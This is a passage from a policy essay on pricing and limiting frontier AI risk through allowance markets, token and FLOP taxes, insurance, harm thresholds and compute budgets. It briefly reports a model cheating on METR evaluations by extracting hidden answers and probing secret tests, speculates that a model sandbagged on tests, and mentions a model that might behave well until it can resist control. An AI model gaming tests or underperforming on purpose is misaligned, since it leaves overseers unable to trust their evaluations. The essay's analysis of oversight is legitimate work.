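Suppose k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, in arbitrary units. Without the scheme, the company does best by using √(1/0.01) = 10 units, for a utility of −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.200. With the scheme, every unit it uses costs 0.01 to run and another 0.01 in lost sales, so it uses only √(1/0.02) = 7.07. If its allowance is 10, it sells the other 2.93 and its utility rises to −0.183. The scheme leaves the company worse off if its allowance is below 8.28.

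### Who buys the allowances?

Bornstein and Bedi assumed the price of 0.01, whereas in a real market the price adjusts until purchases equal sales. Suppose all companies are identical and each holds an allowance of 10. At a price of 0.01, each wants to use 7.07 and sell the rest, but nobody wants to buy. The price therefore falls to zero, and every company goes back to using 10. The scheme then has no effect, much as the European carbon market had little effect when regulators issued too many permits.

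To sustain a price of 0.01, the government has to give each company only 7.07 allowances. The market then clears without any trade and computing falls as promised, but each company's utility also falls, from −0.200 to −0.212.

Differences between companies would create some trade, but they can't make the industry as a whole better off. Every sale is another company's purchase, so the payments cancel out. That leaves the first two terms of the formula, and each company had already made the best choice it could on those. If two otherwise identical companies receive allowances of 9 and 5.14, the first ends up at −0.193 and the second at −0.231, so the first gains less than the second loses. Trading makes a cap cheaper, as it did in the pollution markets, but a cap that binds still costs the industry something. (The public may gain from lower emissions, which the model leaves out.)

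In the proof, computing falls because its price rises. A company's use in the model is (k/(a + b))^(1/(k + 1)), which doesn't depend on its allowance. A plain tax of 0.01 per unit would also reduce use from 10 to 7.07.

More seriously, the allocation formula sets no limit on the total number of allowances, because a company that runs more inference receives more of them. Suppose a company expands from 100 units of inference to 150 while cutting its electricity per unit from 1 to 0.8, and the government lowers the benchmark to 0.9. The company's electricity use rises from 100 units to 120, but once its allocation catches up, it receives 150 × 0.9 = 135 allowances and has 15 to sell.

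Fuel regulators have tried this kind of rule in low carbon fuel standards, which limit the carbon emitted per unit of fuel rather than total emissions. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) showed in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?* that such a standard reduces production of high-carbon fuel but increases production of low-carbon fuel, so total emissions can rise. In their simulations of a national standard for gasoline and ethanol, emissions fell under a broad range of assumptions, at a cost of $80 billion to $760 billion a year. A limit on electricity per FLOP might also reduce total electricity use, but the rule doesn't guarantee it and isn't meant to limit FLOP.

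The benefit to small companies is also doubtful. Only companies above a compute threshold would take part, so a university or start-up below it would have no allowances to sell. A small company above the threshold would receive few, because the formula allocates allowances in proportion to use.

### Taxing tokens or FLOP

If allowances work through their price, a government could charge that price as a tax instead. Bornstein and Bedi mention a proposal to tax data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. They estimate that OpenAI's chatbot uses 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day, so the tax would come to about $16 million a year, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. A tax large enough to slow frontier AI would need a justification other than electricity use.

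Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, proposed a tax on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They were concerned that governments could face a fiscal crisis if AI replaces many workers, because much government revenue comes from taxes on work. At a rate of 10%, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens would pay the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. The revenue would go to the customer's country, which would benefit countries without AI companies or large data centres of their own.

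The cloud company that runs the model would check the AI company's token counts against its own records. If that check failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generated its answers. Irwin and colleagues concede that only these inspections, the most intrusive of the three methods, would work today. A company can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, or hide the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. A firm that runs an open model on its own chips has no cloud company to check its counts. Some AI companies also own their cloud, so they would be checking their own counts.

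Much of this difficulty comes from counting tokens, which a percentage tax hardly requires. A tax of 10% on a bill is an ordinary sales tax, and the tax office can work from the invoice. It also has less effect on use when customers pay a flat subscription. In the model of companies buying access to AI in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), fees per token reduce use, while subscriptions don't affect it. By the same logic, a tax of $2 on a $20 monthly subscription might lead some people to cancel, but those who stay have no reason to ask fewer questions.

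The main alternative is a tax on each FLOP. Irwin and colleagues accept that it might be easier to audit, but they argue that tokens track economic value better. If a company improves its software so that the same 1,000 tokens take half as many FLOP, it pays half as much FLOP tax even though the tokens replace just as much human work. A fixed charge per token would avoid this problem, but they describe a percentage tax, and its revenue would also fall if competition led the company to pass the saving on to customers.

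For safety, the uses a tax exempts matter more than the unit it is charged on. A tax on final consumers exempts training and internal research, and could encourage them. Suppose Birch earns $3 from customers for an hour on a chip, and the same hour is worth $2.80 to its researchers. If Birch can't pass on a 10% token tax, it keeps only $2.70 of the $3, so it gives the chip to its researchers. A minimum share of compute for customers, which the AI Futures Project favours, would have the opposite effect. A FLOP tax on all uses would avoid this shift, but it would tax dangerous and harmless experiments at the same rate.

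Irwin and colleagues also consider the objections that companies might move to countries with lower taxes and that higher prices might keep AI from spreading to people who would benefit. In response to both, they propose exempting small companies and starting the tax only once AI is transforming the economy. They expect resistance from the United States, which threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and suggest that a group of countries act together. Their comparison with oil states, whose governments can neglect citizens because the money comes from oil, raises another worry. A government that relied on token taxes would lose revenue whenever it slowed AI down.

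### When to fix the price and when to fix the amount

Bornstein and Bedi's scheme works like a tax when they assume the price, and like a cap when the market has to find it. If the government knew every company's costs, it could get the same result either way. The choice matters when it has to guess. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman published a rule for this case, which Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, sets out in lecture slides. In simplified notation, it is

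expected advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (c − h) / (2c²)

Here c is how steeply the cost of giving up another unit rises as companies give up more, and h is how steeply that unit's benefit falls. The variance σ² measures the government's uncertainty about costs. A tax is better than a cap if c is larger than h, and worse if c is smaller.

Suppose a country's companies plan to use ten units of compute. Once they have given up q units, giving up a little more is expected to cost them $100 million × q per unit, but the actual cost is equally likely to be $100 million per unit higher or lower. At four units, the expected cost of giving up a little more equals the benefit, at $400 million per unit, so the government aims for four. A cap of six units ensures that companies give up exactly four. Under a tax of $400 million per unit, they give up three if costs are high and five if costs are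 low.

| Compared with giving up four units | If h is $20 million | If h is $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Costs are high, and companies give up three | They save $450 million, but harm rises by $410 million | They save $450 million, but harm rises by $550 million |
| Costs are low, and companies give up five | Harm falls by $390 million, at a cost of $350 million | Harm falls by $250 million, at a cost of $350 million |
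| Better instrument | Tax, by $40 million | Cap, by $100 million |

With h at $20 million, the seventh unit of compute does about as much harm as the sixth, so the government can let the total vary and save money when costs are high. With h at $300 million, even a small excess does a lot of extra harm, so certainty about the total is worth paying for.

The formula can leave out uncertainty about harm only if costs and harm are unrelated. In AI they may rise together, because a breakthrough that makes compute more valuable to companies could also make the resulting models more dangerous. In the first case in the table, suppose the benefit of giving up a unit is $100 million higher when costs are high and $100 million lower when they are low. The tax's $40 million advantage then becomes a $60 million disadvantage, because companies facing a tax give up the least compute when costs are high,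 which is also when compute is most dangerous.

Many people fear that harm from frontier AI will jump once models reach some unknown capability. Whether this justifies a cap depends on how much the government knows about where the jump is. Suppose a disaster causing $4 billion of harm happens once total compute passes a certain point, and that point is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and ten units. Each unit then carries a one-in-ten chance of setting off the disaster, or $400 million of expected harm. Giving up any unit has the same benefit, so h is zero and the rule favours a tax.

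Now suppose tests show that the point lies between six and seven units. A cap of six avoids the disaster. Under a tax of $400 million, companies facing high costs would use seven units, which would save them $450 million and cause $4 billion of damage. The better a government can locate the danger, the stronger its case for a cap. If the government would not accept the disaster at any price, the rule doesn't apply, and the government needs a fixed limit even if it has to guess where to set it.

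Limits may also have an advantage over taxes when the government expects to revise its policy as it learns. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, showed that if companies can trade permits across time, today's permit price reflects the policy they expect later. A government that revises the quantity to maximise society's net benefit can use this to get the best outcome in every period, which it cannot do with a tax that stays fixed between revisions. But letting companies save compute permits creates a risk that one of them will use its saved permits for a single enormous training run.

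The case for a cap also does not automatically extend to trading. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* found that fixed limits for each source can be more efficient than tradable ones when the things being limited are not perfect substitutes, even if the trading ratios reflect their expected benefits. When the benefit of limiting one source doesn't depend on the others, tradable limits are never the best option. Frontier AI may fit that description if the danger of Alder's model depends only on Alder's compute, and likewise for Birch.

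Countries acting separately may choose an instrument that is wrong for the world as a whole. According to *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019), each country does best by applying the rule to its own costs and benefits, at least when the countries' uncertainties are independent. In the second case in the table, a country that suffered only a quarter of the harm would count h as $75 million instead of $300 million. Because that is less than its c of $100 million, it would choose a tax, although a cap would be better for all countries together.

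### Insurance as a price on risk

None of these taxes falls when a company becomes more careful. Bornstein and Bedi briefly suggest rewarding care with a deposit that a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set time. Compulsory insurance develops this idea further, because an insurer can inspect the company and adjust the premium before anything goes wrong.

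The $10 million test environment described earlier would spare its developer $5 million of expected damage and other people $45 million. Suppose the developer is liable for that $45 million and has to insure against it. If the insurer checks the new environment and lowers the premium by $45 million, the developer gains $40 million by building it. If the insurer can't tell whether the environment exists, the premium stays the same and the developer loses $5 million by building it. Insurance has then removed the incentive that liability would have given a developer able to pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard.

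Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article.) Insurance is most promising for large, rare accidents that hurt people other than customers, such as patients whose hospital goes offline, because these people can't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. Competition and the overconfidence of founders in a young industry also lead developers to neglect these accidents. Developers underinvest in safety research because competitors share its benefits, but an insurer that covers the whole industry can pay for the research and recover the money through fewer claims.

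Past experience is mixed but roughly fits this pattern. Companies insured against frequent, minor pollution sometimes took less care, while insurance against catastrophic oil spills and leaks from storage tanks appears to have reduced accidents. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect power stations and bases premiums partly on what they find.

Trout would require only the few frontier developers to insure, each with at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, and would ban them from insuring through their own subsidiaries. Trout warns against a broader requirement that many AI companies carry, say, $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would then exclude catastrophes and make little effort to study the other risks. The largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would have no independent reason to question the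 parent company.

The market would probably not supply this cover. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the limit, but would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout suggests that governments encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide joint cover if the developers don't. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who know the technology best. But the members would also benefit from low premiums, so Trout wants the mutual to hold a high financial-strength rating from an outside agency.

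The hardest part is setting a premium that distinguishes a careful developer from a careless one. Trout accepts that insurers may have to rely on crude measures, such as a company's size and the industries that use its models. The premium would then work much like a tax on activity. It could slow a reckless race, which Trout considers valuable, but it would reward little of the safety work inside the company. Insurers could still make cover conditional on specific precautions, as some cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. Such conditions are in effect mandates, with private insurers checking compliance.

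### What insurers won't cover

Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These are some of the ways an AI accident could become a catastrophe. An insurance mandate could forbid these exclusions, but liability insurance can't cover harm that a company causes on purpose. It also does little about damage that no court can trace to a particular developer.

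Insurers do better with dangers they have anticipated. Cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, despite two huge cyberattacks that year, one of which caused about $3 billion of insured losses. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 caught insurers unprepared, as did the 2020 lockdowns for those that covered business interruption. Governments did no better at foreseeing either event. Trout argues that naming a danger and modelling it, however roughly, makes it much easier to manage.

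Insurance would also cover only part of the largest losses. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, a small fraction of the hundreds of billions in damage that Amodei feared from a swarm of AI agents. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. If a $200 billion accident has a 1% chance of happening this year, the expected harm is $2 billion, but an insurer with a $2 billion limit expects to pay only $20 million.

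A private premium cannot meaningfully price the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim or pay. Insurers could cover it for almost nothing without ever losing money, so competition would drive the premium towards zero. Trout hopes that preventing smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. Better security against model theft may reduce both risks, but preventing smaller catastrophes may help less against a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control.

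Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium for risks that no insurer will take. For extinction, this premium would amount to a tax, and the money could pay for safety work. The government would have to choose a probability of extinction and a dollar value for the loss. If it valued the loss at $100 trillion, an annual probability of one in 10,000 would mean a premium of $10 billion a year, while one in a million would mean $100 million. An ordinary insurer whose estimate was off by a factor of 100 would soon see the error in its claims. The government would receive no claims whichever probability was right, so it would need other evidence for its estimate.

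## Measuring capability and safety on one scale

A permit market has to express everything it trades in one unit. Suppose evaluators give Birch's model 6 points for cyber risk and 4 for biological risk, and the number of permits Birch needs depends on the total. Birch then improves its cyber safeguards, lowering that score to 3, and relaxes its biological safeguards, raising that score to 7. The total is still 10, so Birch needs no extra permits. But if a point of biological risk means ten times as much expected damage as a point of cyber risk, the expected damage has risen from 46 (6 + 40) to 73 (3 + 70). By adding the scores, the government set an exchange rate of one to one between the two risks when it should have been ten to one.

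Under a mandate, the government could set a limit of 6 for cyber risk and another of 4 for biological risk. Birch would then break the biological limit however well it did on cyber. The government might choose both limits badly, but no company could offset a breach of one by staying well below the other. A capability budget needs a single unit too, because no one can apply a limit of 12 points a year until a point is defined.

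### Expected harm as a common unit

One candidate for a common scale is expected harm, the average damage a risk would cause per year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for danger thresholds that all frontier companies could share. Each company currently writes its own. OpenAI treated its GPT-5.5 model as a "High" cyber risk in April 2026, when the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten, but Anthropic's safety policy had no cyber threshold to trigger.

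For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues start from this formula:

expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They apply it to ten kinds of cyberattack and count only the harm that AI adds. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords, they assume that without AI there are 80 million attempts a year, and that a tenth of these succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then assume that a model like Mythos Preview adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, so the extra harm is $19.2 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model over the internet.

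An exposure factor then adjusts this figure for how the company releases the model.

| Form of release | Exposure factor | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use the model online | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Only vetted customers can use it | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
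| Only the company can use it | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted customers ranges so widely because it depends on the attacker. A petty criminal will rarely pass an identity check, whereas a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate business.

### How much of the cyber figure is data

The calculation has two main empirical inputs. The first is an outside estimate, based on security spending and surveys of victims, that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so this uncertainty alone means the $67.9 billion could be anything from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. The second is the network test, but success against a simulated company is only a proxy for success against a real one.

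Most of the rest is what Anterola and colleagues call priors, meaning their own informed guesses. These include the number of attempts AI adds, every exposure factor, and the split of the $500 billion among the ten kinds of attack, which they chose so the parts would add up to the total.

These guesses largely determine the result. Phishing and other attacks by less skilled criminals account for $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion, and that part doesn't depend on the network test. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still be scored at $49.9 billion, so a model that can take over a company's network by itself counts as only 36% more harmful than one that can't. If permit bills were based on this figure, a company would save surprisingly little by removing the ability that worries regulators most.

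The figure also leaves out the use of AI for defence. If defenders prevented three-quarters of the extra harm from less skilled attackers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

Anterola and colleagues make their strong claim only about public access, where the extra harm exceeds $1 billion a year even at the bottom of the range. They take the $1 billion figure from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, so the comparison is loose. They don't claim to know whether vetted access is safe enough, but they calculate that it would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, and they suggest that auditors check whether it does.

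The proposed threshold is much simpler than the harm estimate and doesn't depend on its dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model can complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed allowance of 100 million tokens.

A permit price would depend on the dollar figures, though some errors would cancel out. If cybercrime really costs $1 trillion, the estimate doubles for every model, but the ratio between Alder's cyber risk and Birch's stays the same. That error would matter if a company wanted to trade cyber risk against something else. Errors in the exposure factors wouldn't cancel out even when comparing cyber risks. Moving from public to vetted access would cut a company's assessed harm roughly 200-fold, and nobody has measured whether vetting works that well.

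### Why there is no biological figure

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. An attacker has to complete several stages, from planning to release, and the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. With invented chances of 50%, 10%, 10% and 20%, the overall chance would be 0.1%. An AI model that made the first stage certain would double this to 0.2%, which is still low because the other stages need materials and practical skill. Current models help most with information. But Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation is reducing the practical barriers, and that an attacker who fails at some stages can try another route.

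The formula could not be filled in with numbers for biological attacks. There have been practically no sophisticated ones in modern times, so nobody knows how many people would try or how often they would succeed, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can carefully estimate each stage of a biological attack, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against, whereas errors in cyber estimates eventually show up in records of real break-ins.

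Existing tests don't fill the gap. In Anthropic's trials, participants scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with help from Opus 4.5, but testers judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. A model may also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, which Anterola and colleagues mention as a possible reason for Opus 4.6's lower rating.

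Without a figure for biological risk, the government cannot set an exchange rate between biological and cyber safeguards. Suppose it values a life at $10 million and fears an epidemic that would kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion. Birch asks to relax a biological safeguard in return for a cyber measure that prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year. If relaxing the safeguard raises the annual probability of the epidemic by one in a million, the expected cost is $10 million a year, a hundredth of the benefit. If the increase is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $10 billion a year, ten times the benefit. The government has no data to determine which estimate is closer to the truth.

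### Measuring speed instead of harm

AI that automates AI research could increase many dangers at once, and there is no precedent for estimating the damage. Anterola and colleagues therefore measured the speed of progress. Under their rule, a company crosses the threshold if, for at least three months, its models' capability score rises at least five times as fast as the earlier trend.

They derived this from the companies' own policies. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed-up in progress lasting "several months", while Anthropic's is a doubling over a year. If "several" means three, both amount to 12 extra months of progress, because three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months' worth and a year at double speed produces 24.

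Mythos Preview scored 161 on the index Anthropic uses, against 145 for a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16, and the model stayed under the threshold.

But the two policies are equivalent only in that one calculation. A company that doubled its speed and kept it there would cross Anthropic's threshold after a year but never cross the fivefold one. Something like this may already have happened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra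 of METR thought Anthropic had apparently crossed its own threshold. Anthropic would still be far below the fivefold threshold in the proposed common rule.

The measured speed also depends on which models the evaluators can see. Anthropic had published an earlier figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. A regulator that looked only at released models would have seen less of the acceleration. A company could lower its measured speed by releasing the same model later, so Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may have to check capabilities before release.

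### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a unit for budgets

Anthropic's scores come from its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. A standard test becomes useless for comparison once every good model gets nearly full marks. The ECI gets round this by combining many tests of different difficulty, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index rests on a formula from educational testing:

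expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A test's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Two of the tests have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second, while a model at 140 should score 39% and 25%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using models that took some of the same tests. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

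The index has advantages as a unit for a capability budget. It can continue as long as someone keeps writing harder tests, and no official has to rank the tests by hand. The technical paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also presents the method as a way to detect rapid accelerations. Epoch owns the index independently, but Google DeepMind, which a budget would regulate, funded the paper and helped write it.

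Under a budget of 12 ECI points a year, a company whose best model scored 150 could go up to 162. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so the 8% rise is not meaningful. METR's time horizon is a better guide. It is the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the index began, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 12 points would allow tasks about five times as long.

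Using the index in law would cause several problems. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models or tests, so Birch's model could have a legal score of 161.5 in March and an illegal 162.5 in June without having changed. The regulator could freeze one version of the index, but models would soon reach its ceiling and companies would learn to train for its tests. The scores are also uncertain. If the interval is three points either side of a model's score and the regulator has to be nearly sure of a violation, Birch can exceed the limit by about three points, a quarter of its annual budget. Finally, equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in capability only because Epoch assumes the same shape of curve for every test. A different curve could also fit the data and would space the models differently.

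The index can also miss dangerous specialized models. A model that is excellent at hacking but poor at everything else may have a low ECI, so Epoch publishes a separate cyber index. A government could set one limit for general capability and another for cyber, but it would then have several requirements, as under a mandate.

Most of the tests cover work that a computer can check. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added tasks that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that test results greatly overstate what models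 can do in real research. If he is right, a budget in ECI points could stop a company for gains that matter less than they appear to. It could also miss a sudden improvement in judgement.

### One model, several scores

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different estimates. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its trial submissions to expose the secret tests.

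| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of the three numbers robust. By Epoch's rough conversion, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 23 ECI points, or almost two years of the 12-point budget. More data would narrow the intervals but would not settle how to treat the cheating. Counting it as failure is fair when measuring programming ability, because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But stealing the answer takes some skill at breaking into systems, which a regulator worried about hacking would want to count.

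A model's score can depend as much on how the test is set up as on how it is marked. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model under two set-ups. In the first, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the second, the software around the model also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

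Such differences easily produce false comparisons. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the more basic set-up. Astra scored 62.7% with that set-up. OpenAI had reported in July that *enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* when it tested Sol.

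Testing every model with the same basic set-up makes comparisons between companies fairer. But a budget should limit what people can do with a model, which is a reason to test with the best set-up available, and the best set-up keeps improving. Birch's model could pass in March and exceed the limit in June because someone had written better software around it. The regulator would then have to decide whether Birch had used up next year's budget without training anything.

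### Capability, risk and safety benefit

Risk depends on both a model's capability and who can use it, so even a perfect capability score would not measure safety. In the cyber estimates, the expected harm from the same model is $67.9 billion with public access and $0.32 billion with vetted access.

A measure's safety benefit is the risk it avoids, compared with what would have happened without it. If Birch would otherwise have released its model to everyone, vetting its customers avoids about $67.6 billion of harm a year on those estimates. If Birch was going to vet them anyway, paying it to do so has no safety benefit. If Alder releases an equally capable model to the public a month later, Birch's restraint mostly delays the harm by a month, which is worth about $5.6 billion.

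Rewarding companies for avoided risk requires guessing what they would have done without the reward, as with carbon offsets. Companies would have a reason to announce reckless plans and collect credit for dropping them.

Experience won't correct the guess for rare catastrophes. Suppose a safeguard cuts the annual chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 95% with the safeguard and 90% without it, so such a decade provides almost no evidence about whether the safeguard worked. The economists who studied smog in Los Angeles could compare hundreds of factories inside the permit market with similar ones outside it. But there are only a few frontier companies, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had behaved differently.

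Smaller, more frequent harms are easier to study. Anterola and colleagues hope the incident reports required in the EU and California will improve the cyber estimates. A regulator could use such data to price fraud reasonably well, but it would need a further argument to conclude that measures against fraud also make a catastrophe less likely.

### When a rough price is better than none

Christoph's reply that imperfect pricing beats no pricing is somewhat persuasive. Suppose a safeguard costs Birch $30 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm to other people. With no rule and no price, Birch has little reason to adopt it. If the government offers a permit discount equal to its estimate of the benefit, Birch will adopt the safeguard even if that estimate is only $35 million, just over a third of the true benefit.

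Using one scale works less well once companies can choose among measures. Suppose two safeguards each cost $30 million and prevent $100 million of harm, but the government credits one with $50 million and the other with $150 million. A company that needs $150 million of credit will adopt only the second, and society gets $100 million of protection instead of $150 million. Companies will tend to choose the measures that the government overvalues, so its errors won't average out.

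Rough pricing fails badly when companies can use an overvalued measure to offset an undervalued danger. If a cyber measure earns $1 billion of credit but prevents only $200 million of harm, and Birch uses that credit to drop a biological safeguard that prevents $10 billion of harm, expected harm rises by $9.8 billion. Separate mandates would have kept the biological safeguard in place, so a rough price may be better than no rule but worse than the mandates it replaces.

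A government could limit this danger by letting companies trade only within one kind of risk and setting a fixed minimum for each of the others. Cyber risk is the best candidate for trading because it has the most data, though auditors would first have to measure the exposure factors.

Mandates also have measurement problems. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for a US federal law relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. No accepted measure exists for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, and the proposal never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation and liability depend on the term. Specific duties, such as running a named test, avoid this problem, but a duty to keep severe risk low can't be enforced until someone defines what that means.

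## Capability budgets: limits on research compute and on AI used to build AI

No well-known proposal is called a capability budget. Most designs that would limit capability restrict research instead of setting a maximum capability score. The AI Futures Project drew up the most detailed ones in about a week, after the employees' open letter of July 2026, and calls them tentative.

Under this proposal, the government would first impose a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally, because this rule needs the least preparation. It would then let training resume under one of two rules. Companies would have to either reserve most of their compute for customers and safety research or do their AI research with older models.

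### Reserving compute for customers and safety

In the AI Futures Project's example, a company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The company can keep earning revenue from its existing models. A pause is the extreme case of the same rule, in which the company must use 100% of its compute to serve outside customers.

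Suppose Birch has 100 units of compute and spends 50 of them on capability research. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, cutting those 50 units to 5 would slow progress to √(5/50), or about 32%, of its former speed. Progress slows by less than the 90% cut in compute because Birch would drop its least promising experiments first. The square root and the 50% starting share are both assumptions.

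Safety research also tends to produce findings that make a company's models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes this spillover is worth another 5% of compute. Birch then has the equivalent of 10 units for capability research, so its speed is √(10/50), or about 45%. A year's progress would take 27 months, instead of 38 without the spillover.

The government would test the companies' internal models, perhaps using the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the floors. Suppose it wants a gain of no more than 12 points a year, and Birch gains 20 with both floors in force. Birch would have to slow to 60% of its current speed, so its research compute would have to fall to 36% (0.6²), from the equivalent of 10 units to 3.6. But even if Birch gave up capability research, spillover from its safety research would still be worth 5 units. The government could reach its target only by moving some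 compute from safety research to customers, or by finding safety work with less spillover.

A fixed percentage also allows more research compute as companies buy more chips. If Birch's compute quadruples every year, 5% of it will equal today's 50 units after about 20 months. To keep the restriction effective, the government would have to keep raising the floors or limit research compute in absolute terms.

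Companies could also use the customers' 70% for research. An outside firm could buy access to Birch's model, use it to produce training data or graded attempts at tasks, and sell the results to Birch. Birch could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customer data. During a full pause, companies could still prepare data for later training, and their human researchers could look for ways to run models more cheaply.

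Alder and Birch could still get around the limit by buying each other's models to write research code. Both sales would count as serving an outside customer, although the computing would speed up research at both companies. Auditors would have to check what the largest customers do with a model as well as who they are.

A company without enough customers has to cut its prices or leave chips idle. If Birch can sell only 60 units at its current price, for example, it would have to lower the price to sell 70. Cheaper AI would please customers, but it could also increase misuse, which a rule on research does nothing to prevent.

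### Why companies would have to publish their safety work

A simpler rule would require 25% for safety research and let auditors check that the work qualifies. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell which work qualifies. Much research improves both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably prevents accidents and makes a better product. The company also knows far more about the purpose of its research than the regulator does.

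Requiring publication reduces what a company gains from mislabelling its work. Suppose Birch describes an experiment as safety research when its purpose is to find a better training method. The experiment costs $10 million in computing, and the method would be worth $30 million to Birch as long as Alder doesn't have it. If Birch has to publish the code and results, Alder can adopt the method too, and Birch might gain only $3 million, which is less than the experiment costs, so it would have no reason to run it.

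Requiring companies to publish everything could make the safety research less useful. A company may keep its best models and code out of the experiments to protect its secrets, and researchers would then be studying systems that nobody uses. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions agreed in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors to approve further omissions, and the auditors would make sure that any capability gains were still published. Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety organisations.

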